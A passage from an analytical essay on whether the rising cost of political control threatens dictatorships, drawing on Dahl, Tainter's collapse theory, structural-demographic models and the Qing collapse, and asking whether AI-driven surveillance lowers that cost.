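# The rising cost of political control, and whether AI reverses it

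## What does it mean for control to become more costly?

Political control is the work a government does to keep its subjects from organising against it. Secret policemen, informers, censors, prison guards, riot squads and file clerks all do this work. Every state does some of it, but a dictatorship relies on it far more because it gives its opponents no legal way to compete for office. The dictatorship has to pay for this work every year.

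Some people who write about the very long term worry about a dictatorship that never ends. They use the term "lock-in" for when a regime or its values are very likely to last for a very long time. One economic reply is that control becomes costlier as a society grows more complex, until the regime can no longer pay for it. Complexity here means the number of distinct parts, roles and institutions in a society, and of the arrangements that coordinate them, as in the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's account of why ancient societies collapsed.

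"Costlier" can mean that watching one person costs more, that the whole apparatus of control costs more, or that the apparatus takes a larger share of the state's resources. One of these can rise while another falls, and only a growing share supports the conclusion that the regime will eventually be unable to pay.

### The argument in steps

1. A growing society produces more people, transactions and channels of communication for the regime to watch.
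2. Each addition costs more to control than the one before, or the same spending on it yields less control.
3. Spending on control therefore outgrows the state's revenue, and takes a larger and larger share of it.
4. The regime loosens its grip, or it falls.

In *Polyarchy* (1971), the political scientist Robert Dahl gave a classic account of why there is more to watch. An advanced economy needs engineers, accountants, lawyers and workers who can read a blueprint. It also needs fast communications and thousands of specialised organisations whose staff care about the organisation's purpose. People outside the ruling group therefore gain knowledge, income, contacts and experience in organising. Running a hospital or a trade association, for example, teaches most of the skills needed to run an opposition.

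A little arithmetic gives a feel for the quantities. Dahl (1984), in *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, pointed out that citizens of a large democracy cannot all talk to their representatives, because the number of messages multiplied by the time each one takes soon exceeds the hours in the day. Human censors face the same multiplication. A million messages a day at thirty seconds each come to about 8,300 hours of reading, or more than a thousand censors on eight-hour shifts, and ten million messages need ten times as many. Possible contacts between people grow faster still: ten people can form 45 pairs, twenty people 190. (Most pairs never speak, so that is a ceiling and not a forecast.)

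None of this shows that the ten-millionth message costs more to check than the first, and there are reasons on both sides. A regime usually begins with easy targets, such as newspapers in the capital and known opponents, and later moves on to harder ones, such as private conversation and remote districts. It also has to monitor its own apparatus. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), the economist Anthony Downs proposed a law that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another, and his examples were the American agencies that audit other agencies. On the other side, a large system can spread the cost of its buildings and equipment over more people, which lowers the cost per person.

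Nearly all of the argument is empirical. In principle, we can measure how fast the things to be watched multiply, what each one costs to control and how fast revenue grows, then calculate whether control's share of revenue rises. The "therefore" in the third step is the weakest inference, because the same growth that multiplies messages and organisations also raises revenue. The last step is a claim about how rulers behave under pressure, which accounting can't settle.

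Dahl recognized that the Soviet Union and East Germany were difficult cases for his argument, because they combined rather advanced economies with centrally dominated societies. He predicted that this domination would become harder and harder to maintain as they developed. Both states had disappeared by the end of 1991, which fits his prediction but does not show that the cost of control was the reason.

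### Fixed, marginal and total cost

In a bakery, the oven is a *fixed cost* because the baker must pay for it to bake at all, and pays the same however many loaves come out. The *marginal cost* is the flour and the few minutes of work that go into one more loaf. The *total cost* is the cost of the oven plus the flour and work for every loaf, and the *unit cost* is that total divided by the number of loaves.

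Suppose a bakery's oven costs 1,000 a month and each loaf costs 1 in ingredients and labour. Baking a thousand loaves a month costs 2,000, or 2 per loaf. Baking ten thousand costs 11,000, or 1.10 per loaf. A telephone-tapping centre has the same cost structure. The exchange equipment is a fixed cost, like the oven, and the marginal cost is the cost of listening to one more line. As the number of lines grows, the total cost can rise steeply while the average cost per line falls.

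*Diminishing marginal returns* mean, by contrast, that each additional unit of spending yields less than the one before. If one censor finds 100 forbidden letters a month and a second, on the same wage, finds only 50 more, each letter the second censor finds costs twice as much, even though the cost of reading a letter has not changed. Whether control has become more costly therefore depends on what is counted, since the cost per message read may fall for years while the cost per conspiracy discovered rises.

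The *burden of control* is total spending on control as a share of state revenue or national output. This burden can fall even as spending rises. Similarly, if a family's monthly rent rises from 800 to 1,000 while its monthly income doubles from 2,000 to 4,000, its rent falls from 40% to 25% of its income.

### Total and partial control

How much a regime must spend depends on what it is trying to achieve. *Total control* means detecting and stopping every organised challenge before it can act. *Partial control* means hindering or punishing enough dissent to stay in power, while letting some through. Similarly, a shopkeeper who wants to prevent every theft has to search every customer at the door, which is expensive and drives customers away. Most shopkeepers instead install a camera, prosecute an occasional thief, and accept the remaining losses.

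Partial control gets much of its effect from fear. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, observe that people censor themselves because someone might be watching, so the regime gets more obedience than its monitoring could enforce. They also describe how a government can survive even when its surveillance fails badly. Iran had installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. The cameras did not stop the women, and they did not keep millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

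Rulers have kept power even when their attempt at total control was a disaster. The economic argument has to account for such cases. As a society grows complex, stopping every challenge in advance may come to require more resources than a regime has, but this may not threaten a regime that never needed to do so.

### The test: unit cost, quantity and revenue

One formula brings the costs together:

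**Burden of control = unit cost × quantity controlled ÷ revenue**

The quantity can be people, messages, organisations or places, as long as the unit cost is per unit of the same thing. For the burden to stay level, the product of the yearly growth factors in the numerator must equal the yearly growth factor of revenue, the denominator.

Take a state in which the quantity to be controlled grows 12% a year and revenue grows 5%. If unit cost does not change, the burden grows by a factor of 1.12 ÷ 1.05, or about 6.7% a year. To hold the burden steady, unit cost must shrink each year by a factor of 1.05 ÷ 1.12 = 0.9375, which is a fall of 6.25%. The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual country. Here is what they do to a state that starts by spending 5% of its revenue on control:

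| Yearly change in unit cost | Burden at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| Falls 6.25% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Falls 10% | 5% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

The first row shows that the burden can rise without any increase in unit cost if the quantity grows faster than revenue. The claim that each addition costs more than the last therefore strengthens the argument but is not always necessary to it. A single improvement, however large, gives only temporary relief. If an invention halved the unit cost once and nothing else changed, the state in the first row would return to its old burden in a little under eleven years. Over a long period, the burden falls only if unit cost keeps falling faster than the quantity outgrows revenue.

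The three terms in the formula also affect one another, and a forecast that treats them as independent will go wrong. A ruler can reduce the quantity by banning associations or cutting off the internet, but an advanced economy depends on those channels, so revenue falls. Coercion has a similar effect. Dahl argued that people, especially technicians, managers and scientists, work less productively under threat than when they cooperate willingly. The state then collects less revenue, a loss that doesn't appear in the police budget. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* raises the possibility that tools of control create the discontent they are meant to suppress, which would increase the quantity.

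### Why a rising budget alone proves nothing

Rising security spending does not by itself show that repression is becoming unaffordable, though it is often taken as proof. Revenue may have grown faster than spending, as with the family and its rent. Police wages may have risen along with everyone else's. Or the regime may be buying more control because control has become cheaper. Downs assumed that officials seek to attain more of a goal when the cost of reaching it falls. Economists call it a rebound effect when a fall in unit cost increases use so much that total spending falls little or even rises. An outsider who sees only total spending cannot tell such a regime from one that is struggling to maintain control.

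Downs also pointed out that budgets in general measure what governments spend, not what they achieve. A security ministry that doubles its spending may have doubled its control, or it may only have hired twice as many people to do work of no use.

Total spending is a poor measure of the burden of control. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* cites research by two groups, the African Digital Rights Network and the Institute of Development Studies. Their study, from March 2026, found that 11 or more African governments had together spent over $2 billion on AI-enabled surveillance of cities. Nigeria spent over $470 million and Mauritius $456 million, but Nigeria has more than 200 million inhabitants and Mauritius about 1.3 million, so Nigeria spent roughly $2 per person and Mauritius about $350. Measuring the burden would also require each government's revenue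 over the same years. China's much larger security budget needs the same adjustments before it can be used as evidence for or against the argument.

### How a regime can fall without running out of money

In Dahl's account, prosperity can endanger a dictatorship even when the government has plenty of money. Rulers who succeed in modernising the economy also create educated, well-connected groups that want a say in government, and so lose their monopoly over jobs, status and rewards. They still have the police, but violence is a poor way to manage people whose work depends on initiative.

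Dahl also proposed axioms about when a government tolerates its opponents. It is more likely to do so the less it expects toleration to cost and the more it expects suppression to cost. The more the cost of suppression exceeds the cost of toleration, the better the chances of a competitive system. These costs include everything the rulers stand to lose, not only money. Rulers who expect a comfortable retirement may give way while they can still easily afford suppression, whereas a ruler who expects to be executed will keep funding it long after it stops making financial sense. There is therefore no fixed burden of control, whether 10% of revenue or any other figure, at which rulers give way.

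Loosening control is also risky. Dahl noted that independent organisations spring up as soon as an authoritarian regime relaxes its controls. His examples were Czechoslovakia in 1968, Poland during the rise of Solidarity, Italy, Germany and Japan after 1945, and Argentina after the Falklands war. Suppression had evidently held down the wish to organise without removing it, so a regime has to keep paying for suppression every year. These cases ended in different ways. Military defeat did more than the cost of policing to end the regimes in Italy, Germany, Japan and Argentina. In Czechoslovakia, a Soviet-led invasion restored the control that the local party had let slip, which shows that a dependent regime can draw on its patron's means as well as its own.

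A government can also loosen some controls while keeping others. In December 2022, after nationwide protests and amid economic and administrative strain, Beijing dropped most of its pandemic restrictions. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the authorities meanwhile detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of what had happened. Because Beijing ended an expensive programme of control but continued political repression, the case is hard to classify as either keeping control or giving it up.

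### The rival claim about AI

A growing number of writers hold that artificial intelligence reverses the rising cost of control. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who criticise the idea, summarise it as the belief that AI makes repression "cheaper, faster, and more precise". The essay in African Arguments begins "Dictatorship used to be expensive" and says that a state can now buy software to do some of the work that once took informants, prisons and police files. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's example of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, which never had enough people to read millions of reports on millions of citizens every day, a limit that AI removes. The Insider expects language models to let the Chinese authorities extend their control while keeping costs to a minimum. In terms of the formula, these writers expect the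 unit cost of control, beginning with the cost of watching one more person, to fall faster than the quantity to be controlled outgrows revenue.

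## Do complex societies face diminishing returns?

The idea that a growing society becomes ever harder to maintain owes much to archaeology. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter (1988) sought a single explanation for the fall of the Western Roman Empire, the Maya cities of the southern lowlands and the Chaco settlements of the American Southwest. He defined collapse as a significant loss of complexity within a few decades, in a society that had maintained or been building towards that complexity for more than a generation or two. The breakup of Charlemagne's empire doesn't count because it came too soon.

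Earlier writers had blamed droughts, invaders, epidemics and bad rulers for the collapse of complex societies. Tainter objected that such societies meet these troubles all the time and usually survive them. Rome had fought Germanic tribes for centuries, so invasion alone cannot explain why the Western Empire fell to them in the fifth century. He looked instead for something that weakens a society over time.

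### How the theory works

In Tainter's account, societies solve problems by becoming more complex. A village with failing harvests digs canals, and then needs someone to share out the water and someone else to settle disputes about it. Neither grows food, so the farmers have to feed them. Complexity always needs energy, and before coal and oil most of that energy came from human labour. Tainter quotes an estimate by the anthropologist Leslie White that a society running on human muscle has about a twentieth of a horsepower per person, compared with hundreds or thousands in an industrial society.

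People also tend to try the cheapest solution first. As England's forests thinned, people turned from wood to coal, which was dirtier and cost more to dig and carry. Once they had used up the shallow seams, they had to dig deeper mines, which flooded. In medicine, the basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000, while overcoming the remaining diseases tends to cost more and add less to average life expectancy.

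The costs of old solutions remain. Tainter observes that tax rates, standing armies and numbers of specialists rarely shrink. Eventually the society spends its whole surplus on running costs and has no reserve for a bad year. A drought or invasion that it would once have survived can now bring it down, and given enough time one will come. Its subjects also have less reason to save it, because they pay more tax for worse roads and weaker frontiers, and a province may do better on its own.

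Tainter argues that a society continues adding parts past the best point because it keeps facing new problems. Foragers who run short of food can scatter over a wider area, but a dense farming population usually cannot, so it adds another layer of organisation.

### The curve of costs and benefits

Tainter drew the theory as a curve, with the level of complexity along the bottom and its benefits up the side. The curve climbs, flattens, reaches a peak and turns down. He put no numbers on it, so the ones here are invented:

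| Place on the curve | Cost of complexity | Total benefit | Average benefit per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns begin to fall | 20 | 60 | 3 |
| Benefits peak | 40 | 80 | 2 |
| Benefits back at the earlier level | 60 | 60 | 1 |

Complexity brings large benefits for its cost until returns begin to fall. Benefits then keep rising toward a peak, but 20 more units of cost bring only 20 more units of benefit. Tainter expects taxes, inflation and discontent to grow in this stretch, along with spending on research as people look for a way out. After the peak, every addition of complexity lowers the total benefit. In the last row, the society bears 60 units of cost for the benefit it once got for 20. Its regions could return to a simpler arrangement and get the same benefit for 40 fewer units, so breaking away becomes attractive to many of them.

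Investment can still be worthwhile when returns are falling, however. If those 20 extra units of cost had brought 40 units of benefit instead of 20, they would have been worth spending, even though earlier units had higher returns. Further investment becomes harmful when the next unit adds more cost than benefit. A society could therefore spend a very long time on the flattening part of Tainter's curve without being in danger. The curve cannot show where the danger begins, because it has no common unit for costs and benefits.

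### Evidence from research and administration

Tainter looked for evidence of diminishing returns in modern countries because they keep better records than ancient ones. American industry increased its research staff 5.6 times between 1930 and 1954, while corporate patents rose only 23% between the late 1930s and the late 1950s. In nearly all of 50 countries surveyed, inventions per scientist and engineer fell between the late 1960s and the late 1970s.

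Patents are a crude measure of discovery. The economist Fritz Machlup, who compiled much of the American data, attributed most of the decline to the growth of military research, which seldom produces patents. Tainter replied that patents per scientist and engineer had been falling since 1900, and that patenting had also slowed in fields with little military connection, such as typewriters and sewing machines. This is a good answer to Machlup, but it doesn't show what the patents were worth, because a count gives major and minor inventions the same weight.

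Tainter returned to the subject in 2010 with Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo, and other recent evidence also suggests diminishing returns. Roman's *Theories and Models* (2023), a review of explanations for collapse, reports a decline in patents per inventor and a hundredfold drop in the efficiency of pharmaceutical research between 1950 and 2010. Tainter also reports the more hopeful view of the economic historian W. W. Rostow, that returns eventually fall within each branch of science but keep rising for science as a whole.

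Tainter took his figures on administration from C. Northcote Parkinson, a critic of bureaucracy. Between 1914 and 1967, the British navy shrank from 542 ships to 114, while the number of Admiralty officials and clerks rose from 4,366 to 33,574. Parkinson blamed self-serving officials. Tainter disagreed, because private companies in several countries had also come to employ more administrators per production worker, even though they have to watch their costs. But a warship of 1967 was far more complicated than one of 1914, so the number of officials per ship is a poor measure of what the navy got for its money.

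### The later Roman Empire

Rome is Tainter's most detailed example. At first, conquest more than paid for itself. The Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia in 167 BC, which allowed them to stop taxing themselves, and the annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget from 100 million to 200 million sesterces. Later wars were less profitable. The loot from the campaigns of Trajan, who reigned from 98 to 117, apparently did not cover their cost. Without new treasuries to seize, the empire had to pay for its army, its officials and Rome's free grain out of each year's taxes, which fell mostly on farming.

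The army was always the largest expense. It grew from 25 legions under Augustus to 33 under the Severan emperors two centuries later, and a legionary's yearly pay rose from 225 denarii to 750. To cover these costs, emperors put less silver in the coins. The denarius averaged about 92% silver under Nero and 58% under Septimius Severus, and by the 260s the coin that had largely replaced it contained less than 5%. Part of the rise in pay was therefore only nominal, since 750 of Severus's denarii held as much silver as about 480 of Nero's of the same weight.

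Tainter's figures also allow a rough estimate of the burden of army pay in the early empire. If a legion had about 5,000 men, basic pay for Augustus's 25 legions came to some 112 million sesterces a year (a denarius was worth four sesterces), or 22% of a revenue of 500 million. Vespasian, who reigned from 69 to 79, had 30 legions at the same rate of pay, but revenue had grown to between 1,200 and 1,500 million (Tainter's text gives this in thousands, evidently a slip), so the share fell to about 10%. The estimate leaves out auxiliary troops, officers and supplies, but it suggests that the burden could fall for decades while the army grew.

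In the third century the Roman Empire nearly broke apart. Between 235 and 284 it had at least 27 recognised emperors, repeated invasions and a return of the plague. Diocletian and Constantine rebuilt it, but the new system was more expensive to run. The army grew from a little over 300,000 before 235 to between 500,000 and 600,000. The civil service may have doubled in size, though its expansion cost only as much as two or three extra legions. One contemporary complained that taxes had doubled between 324 and 364. Small farmers owed about a third of their crop in tax, and in some provinces owners abandoned between a third and a half of the arable land. Some subjects came to prefer the invaders. In 378, Balkan miners went over to the Visigoths as a group.

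Tainter took most of these numbers from historians, above all A. H. M. Jones, and added the interpretation. The Eastern Empire does not easily fit that interpretation. It had gone through the same reforms, yet it outlived the West by nearly a thousand years, and Constantine's gold coin kept its value for seven centuries. Tainter notes that taxes in the East stopped rising under the emperor Valens and later came down somewhat, while in the West they remained crushing. That may well explain the difference, but since the two halves were equally complex, it does so through policy and circumstance rather than complexity.

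The later empire also collected much of its tax in grain and other supplies, so its budget cannot show what share of its resources went to the army. Tainter himself wrote that no ancient society that collapsed kept the records needed for a quantitative test. The account of rising costs in Rome is plausible, but the figures for the burden that would confirm it are missing.

### How energy and innovation postpone the decline

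Tainter thought a society could delay decline by finding a new source of energy or a useful invention, after which the curve climbs again before flattening at a higher level. Ancient empires gained an energy subsidy through conquest, which gave them the stored surplus and yearly harvests of other peoples. The gain was largest at the start and shrank as the conquerors paid for garrisons and granted rights to their new subjects. Industrial societies found their subsidy in fossil fuels. In *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* (1996), Tainter argued that systems for solving problems eventually need growing energy subsidies or they collapse. He argued in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability* (2011) that saving energy would not be enough, because complexity mostly grows in response to problems and forces people to use more resources.

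He was less hopeful about invention, because research also has diminishing returns. He cited the economist F. M. Scherer, who reasoned that if research spending must grow by 4 or 5% a year to raise productivity by 2%, everyone will eventually have to be a scientist.

This reasoning may not hold for modern economies. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025), which applies the theory to digital technology, points out that Tainter studied much smaller and simpler societies. Modern societies depend heavily on one another and rely on constant innovation, which delays the fall in returns. The theory sets no limit on how long a delay can last. If a subsidy can hold off decline for centuries, a regime could last for centuries despite diminishing returns.

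### A model in which depletion does the damage

Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, built a computer model to see whether they could reproduce Tainter's curve. It treats a society as a chain of stocks, like tanks connected by pipes. In the simplest version there are two stocks, natural resources (R) and the economy (E). Production moves material from the first tank to the second, and it runs faster when either tank is fuller. The economy also wears out at a steady rate. With constants a and b, the changes at each moment are:

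**Change in R = −a × R × E**

**Change in E = a × R × E − b × E**

The economy grows as long as a × R is larger than b, and shrinks afterwards. Suppose R starts at 1, a is 0.4 and b is 0.1. The economy stops growing when R has fallen to 0.25, which means a quarter of the resources remain.

Production is a × R × E, where R is resources and E is the size of the economy. An economy of a given size therefore produces less in decline than it did during growth, because fewer resources are left.

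The fuller version of the model adds pollution and a stock called bureaucracy, which covers the army, the court, the priesthood and everyone else who produces no resources. Bureaucracy drains the economy but also raises production a little, for example by enforcing property rights. In most runs, the decline is faster than the growth. Cutting the bureaucracy during the decline does not restore prosperity. Bardi and colleagues found similar loops in data on Roman coinage and army size, American whaling and Japanese fishing.

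In their 2018 preprint, Bardi and colleagues took these results as support for Tainter. The journal version, *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2019), instead concludes from the same model that resource depletion causes the decline and that complexity falls as a result. Rome's shortage of silver fits this reading. Tainter treated the debased coinage as a sign of rising state costs, but Bardi and colleagues point out that his book never mentions the depletion of Rome's Spanish silver and gold mines.

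The model cannot show which cause was at work. It has a limited stock of resources but no rule that gives complexity diminishing returns, so only depletion could start a decline. It does show that a curve like Tainter's can appear without his mechanism, which makes the shape of the curve weak evidence for his theory. In Tainter's favor, Roman notes that societies have always dealt with scarce resources, usually by becoming more complex, so depletion alone does not explain why they eventually fail to cope.

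### Objections to the idea of collapse

Some scholars doubt that "collapse" is a useful concept, because art and literature often survive the end of a state. Tainter replied that he meant a political process, so a surviving literary tradition does not contradict his theory. This answers the objection, but it limits the theory to the loss of institutions and leaves open whether ordinary people were worse off. *Growth and Decline* (Roman and Palmer 2019) also mentions a wider debate about which cases count as collapse. Even Rome is hard to classify, because Tainter's definition allows a collapse no more than a few decades, whereas Roman describes the empire's returns as diminishing over 400 years.

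Measuring complexity is harder still. *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (2021), a simulation inspired by Tainter, acknowledges that evidence on how complexity changes over time is scarce. Tainter's signs of complexity include specialised occupations, central control, flows of information, monuments and the size of the territory, but these can move in opposite directions. The later Roman state had more officials, provinces and regulations than before, while many of its towns and much of its farmland shrank, so it is unclear whether its complexity rose or fell.

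The theory also risks being circular. If the only evidence of falling returns is the collapse itself, falling returns can't explain the collapse. Tainter can answer that Rome's coins lost silver and its taxes rose long before the Western Empire fell. But states that recover show the same symptoms, and the theory doesn't specify how severe the symptoms must be to cause collapse. A defender can also explain any state's survival by saying it found a subsidy in time.

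### Does the theory cover political control?

Tainter wrote about the costs of a whole society, and policing is only one of them. He wrote that rulers can secure obedience with benefits, such as Rome's free bread and games, or with force. People soon come to expect the benefits, so the ruler must pay more for the same loyalty, and a ruler who cuts them has to spend more on coercion. Tainter admitted that figures on what coercion achieves are rare, but he thought it reasonable to infer that obedience does not grow in proportion to the money spent enforcing it.

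The only figures Tainter gives are for American crime, which rose 258% between 1960 and 1973, while spending on law enforcement rose 332%. Spending per crime therefore rose by about a fifth, but consumer prices rose by about half. If the spending figures aren't adjusted for inflation, which Tainter doesn't specify, real spending per crime fell. Crime is also a poor stand-in for political opposition. For both reasons, the figures are weak support for a general law about the cost of control.

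Diminishing returns for a whole society also don't imply diminishing returns for its police. A state's running costs could climb from 30% to 45% of national output while its secret police take 2% throughout. The state may then go bankrupt because of wars or pensions and fail to pay its policemen, even though policing never took a larger share of output. Ancient evidence can't separate policing costs from other state costs, since Rome's army both defended the frontier and put down revolts.

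The end of a regime is also a different event from the collapse of a society. East Germany's dictatorship ended in 1990 without the loss of complexity that Tainter's definition requires. Its factories, hospitals and railways became part of a larger and richer state. The opposite can happen too, when a society breaks up into smaller and simpler tyrannies. The theory covers the survival of institutions in general, and the argument against permanent dictatorship needs a claim about one kind of rule. (Other theories put the fall of states down to conflict among elites and strained public finances.)

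Tainter's account of Rome suggests that falling returns can lead to tighter control. Diocletian and his successors made sons follow their fathers into essential occupations, tied farm tenants to the land and made neighbours pay the tax on abandoned fields. *Resource Depletion and the End of Empires IV* argues more generally that declining empires tend to use coercion to maintain themselves. Roman and Palmer, who modelled army size and the debasement of coins, likewise argue that the policies needed to prevent Rome's decline required a high degree of central control. The Western Empire lasted almost two centuries after Diocletian came to power, and its rising costs did not free its subjects during that time.

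One part of the theory does apply well to political control. Tainter, citing the archaeologist Gregory Johnson, says that when a growing group has more information than its members can handle, their work gets worse and the group adds a hierarchy to sort the information. A secret police force has the same problem, which is a specific reason to expect the unit cost of surveillance to rise, at least as long as people have to read the information collected.

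### Would AI be a subsidy or another layer?

AI uses electricity and chips rather than supplying energy, so in Tainter's scheme it belongs with technical inventions, not with energy sources such as coal or conquest. But it acts directly on information handling, one of the areas where he found falling returns. If software reads the reports that clerks used to read, and does it well enough, those returns rise again.

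AI also fits his definition of complexity, because it brings new specialists, suppliers and institutions that someone has to coordinate. An invention can add complexity and still be a subsidy. The steam engine made coal mining more complicated, but it also pumped out flooded mines, which let miners reach coal they otherwise couldn't. AI is a subsidy for a police state if it lowers the total cost of discovering a conspiracy, including the cost of the engineers, the electricity and the officials who check the software's results. If it raises that total, it has only added complexity.

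Tainter would expect the benefits of even a real subsidy to shrink over time. Improvements to the steam engine saved less and less fuel. Doubling an engine's efficiency in the twentieth century saved much less than a 10% improvement had in the eighteenth. If AI followed the same course, it would relieve a police state's rising costs only temporarily. Roman already lists the growing expense and environmental damage of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, as a case of diminishing returns. But a censor mainly pays to use existing models to read messages, which is a separate expense from building better ones.

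Scherer's warning that everyone would have to become a scientist assumes that only people do research. If AI systems did a growing share of it, the supply of researchers would no longer limit how much could be done, and electricity and hardware would matter more. Coal similarly made work less dependent on human muscle, and Tainter counts fossil fuels among the subsidies that allowed modern societies to keep growing.

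## Does the cost of keeping order bring states down?

The sociologist Jack Goldstone set out structural-demographic theory in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). It tries to explain why governments fall, even when the society survives. Peter Turchin, an ecologist turned historian, later developed much of its mathematics. Tainter looked at society as a whole, while Goldstone and Turchin follow the general population, the elites and the state. In their theory, the state's shortage of money is only one of three sources of danger.

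Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, recounts Goldstone's comparison of revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds over decades until a small event releases it. Nobody could have predicted that a Tunisian fruit seller would set himself on fire and trigger an uprising, but wages, public debt and the number of people competing for high office change slowly enough to measure.

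### How the pressures build

When a farming country's population grows faster than its harvests, each family has less land, real wages fall, and young people who can't find work in the villages move to the cities, where they can organise more easily. An unusually large generation of people in their twenties makes this worse, because they compete for the same jobs and are more open to radical ideas. An industrial country can face the same pressures without a land shortage if the supply of workers outgrows demand and wages grow more slowly than the economy.

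Cheap labour is good for employers. They keep a larger share of what the economy produces, and more commoners become rich enough to want a title or a government post for a son. The number of such posts hardly grows. Turchin calls the result elite overproduction. A rejected candidate for office can be more dangerous to a government than a hungry farmer, because he has the education and contacts to lead a revolt. (Dahl worried about similar people in modern economies.)

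Meanwhile the state needs more officials, public works and soldiers for its larger population. Tax revenue doesn't keep up, since the poor have little to spare and the rich resist paying. A government short of money may sell offices, which attracts still more aspirants, or neglect famine relief, which erodes public trust. But a civil war kills many people and leaves more land for each survivor, which is one reason these crises eventually end.

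The state pays for order from its budget, where soldiers and police compete for money with everyone else on the payroll. Elite salaries are a particular problem because a government that creates posts to calm ambitious graduates has to pay them every year, and if it dismisses them to save money, it gains opponents who know how the state works. Keeping order also costs much more once a revolt has begun, so high spending on repression can be a result of the crisis as well as a cause.

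### The political stress index

Goldstone proposed combining the pressures into one number. In Turchin's version:

**Political stress index = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress**

*Mass mobilisation potential* represents the readiness of ordinary people to rise up. Turchin divides output per head by the typical worker's wage, so that lower relative wages give a higher score, then multiplies the result by the share of people living in cities and the share aged 20 to 29. *Elite mobilisation potential* represents rivalry among elites. It is the number of elites per government job, divided by the average elite income relative to output per head. *State fiscal distress* is public debt as a share of national output, multiplied by a measure of public distrust in the state.

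Only changes in the index matter, so each factor can start at 1 in a quiet year. The other numbers here are invented:

| Situation | Mass factor | Elite factor | Fiscal factor | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three pressures double | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| More unrest below and at the top, sound finances | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |

Pressure on the population and the elites is twice as high in the last row as in the row above, but the index is only half as high because the fiscal factor is low. Adding the factors would reverse the ranking, with 8.25 for the last row and 6 for the one above. Multiplying them therefore implies that a solvent and trusted state can withstand a great deal of discontent. If that is right, a dictator with plenty of oil revenue could stay in power for decades despite angry students.

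The American Civil War shows that a state can also break down without a fiscal crisis. Turchin applied the index to the decades before 1861 and found no such crisis, so he held the fiscal factor constant. The other two factors alone made the index rise sharply in the 1850s.

Turchin's fiscal factor also doesn't measure spending on repression. Two equally distrusted governments with debts of 80% of output get the same score, even if one borrowed to pay its secret police and the other to build railways. A third government could spend a fifth of its revenue on police, balance its budget and score better than both. Linking the index to the burden of control requires separate evidence that this spending is large enough to drive the debt, and that the government can't cover it by raising taxes or cutting something else.

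### The fall of the Qing dynasty

Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, including Turchin, tested the theory on China's last imperial dynasty in *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (2023). They adapted each factor to the surviving records.

For popular misery they used the amount of farmland per person. China's population grew from 125 million in 1700 to over 400 million in 1850, while its farmland hardly expanded. Land per head fell from 7.87 to 2.78 *mu*, or from about half a hectare to a sixth of one. (The article's text dates these two figures to 1736 and 1851 and its table to 1600 and 1887, so they are best treated as rough.)

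They measured rivalry among elites by the number of *jinshi* degrees, the highest in the civil service examinations, awarded per head of population. Competition was already stiff at the stage below, the metropolitan examination. In 1691, 154 of 2,500 candidates (6.2%) passed it, and in 1850, 209 of 6,000 (3.5%) did. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, had failed the civil examinations four times.

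Their fiscal factor is the budget deficit as a share of revenue. Unlike Turchin's, it reflects the cost of control when that cost pushes the state into deficit. Suppressing the White Lotus rebellion around 1800 cost about 53 million taels of silver. The Taiping Rebellion cost more than 290 million, and the other revolts of the period cost about another 23.55 million a year. Revenue rose more slowly than spending, and the surpluses that had lasted until 1840 disappeared. War indemnities and military modernisation added to the deficit, while ordinary administrative costs changed little.

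The government had few ways to cover the gap. It was committed to light taxes and had no modern banking system to borrow from, so it sold more than 315,000 academic degrees between 1820 and 1850. The sales raised money but also increased the number of degree holders without a post.

Orlandi and colleagues measured unrest by counting the years of internal war in each decade, so a revolt lasting from 1850 to 1852 adds three. Their data covered 57 internal conflicts over 28 decades. The index accounted for about half of the variation in unrest (an adjusted R² of 0.5), more than any of its factors did alone or in pairs. It predicted unrest best ten years ahead. Droughts, famines and foreign wars showed no significant relationship with internal war.

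That is a respectable result, but the 28 decades provide less evidence than 28 independent observations would. Orlandi and colleagues filled in estimates for many missing years with smooth curves, so neighbouring decades are related. Two of the three factors also largely measure the same thing. Farmland and the number of degrees both stayed fairly level, so the mass factor and the elite factor rose mainly because the population did. Their product behaves rather like the population squared, and it is hard to separate poverty from elite rivalry with this test.

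Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because revolts raised the deficit and the deficit is part of the index that predicts revolts. The statistical model partly corrects for this by controlling for the amount of fighting in the previous decade. But a year of a huge rebellion counts the same as a year of a small one, although the huge one does far more damage to the budget. Some of the index's predictive power may therefore come from the size of revolts already under way.

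The dynasty paid the enormous cost of restoring order and survived for another half-century. The index peaked between 1840 and 1850, but the Qing did not fall until the revolution of 1911–12. The pressures eased somewhat in between, partly because the wars had reduced the population and partly because the court created more posts. The army caused more lasting trouble, because military leaders who had served the dynasty well grew powerful, diverted much of the remaining surplus to themselves and split into factions. Economists would call this an agency cost, a loss a ruler suffers because the people who carry out his orders have their own aims. Defeats by foreign powers, and the anger they caused at home, also contributed to the dynasty's fall.

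Autocracy can survive the fall of a dynasty. Goldstone found that similar pressures had weakened the Ming, who ruled China until 1644. The Qing, who followed them, also claimed to rule by the Mandate of Heaven and kept many Ming administrative practices.

### Hindsight and the choice of measures

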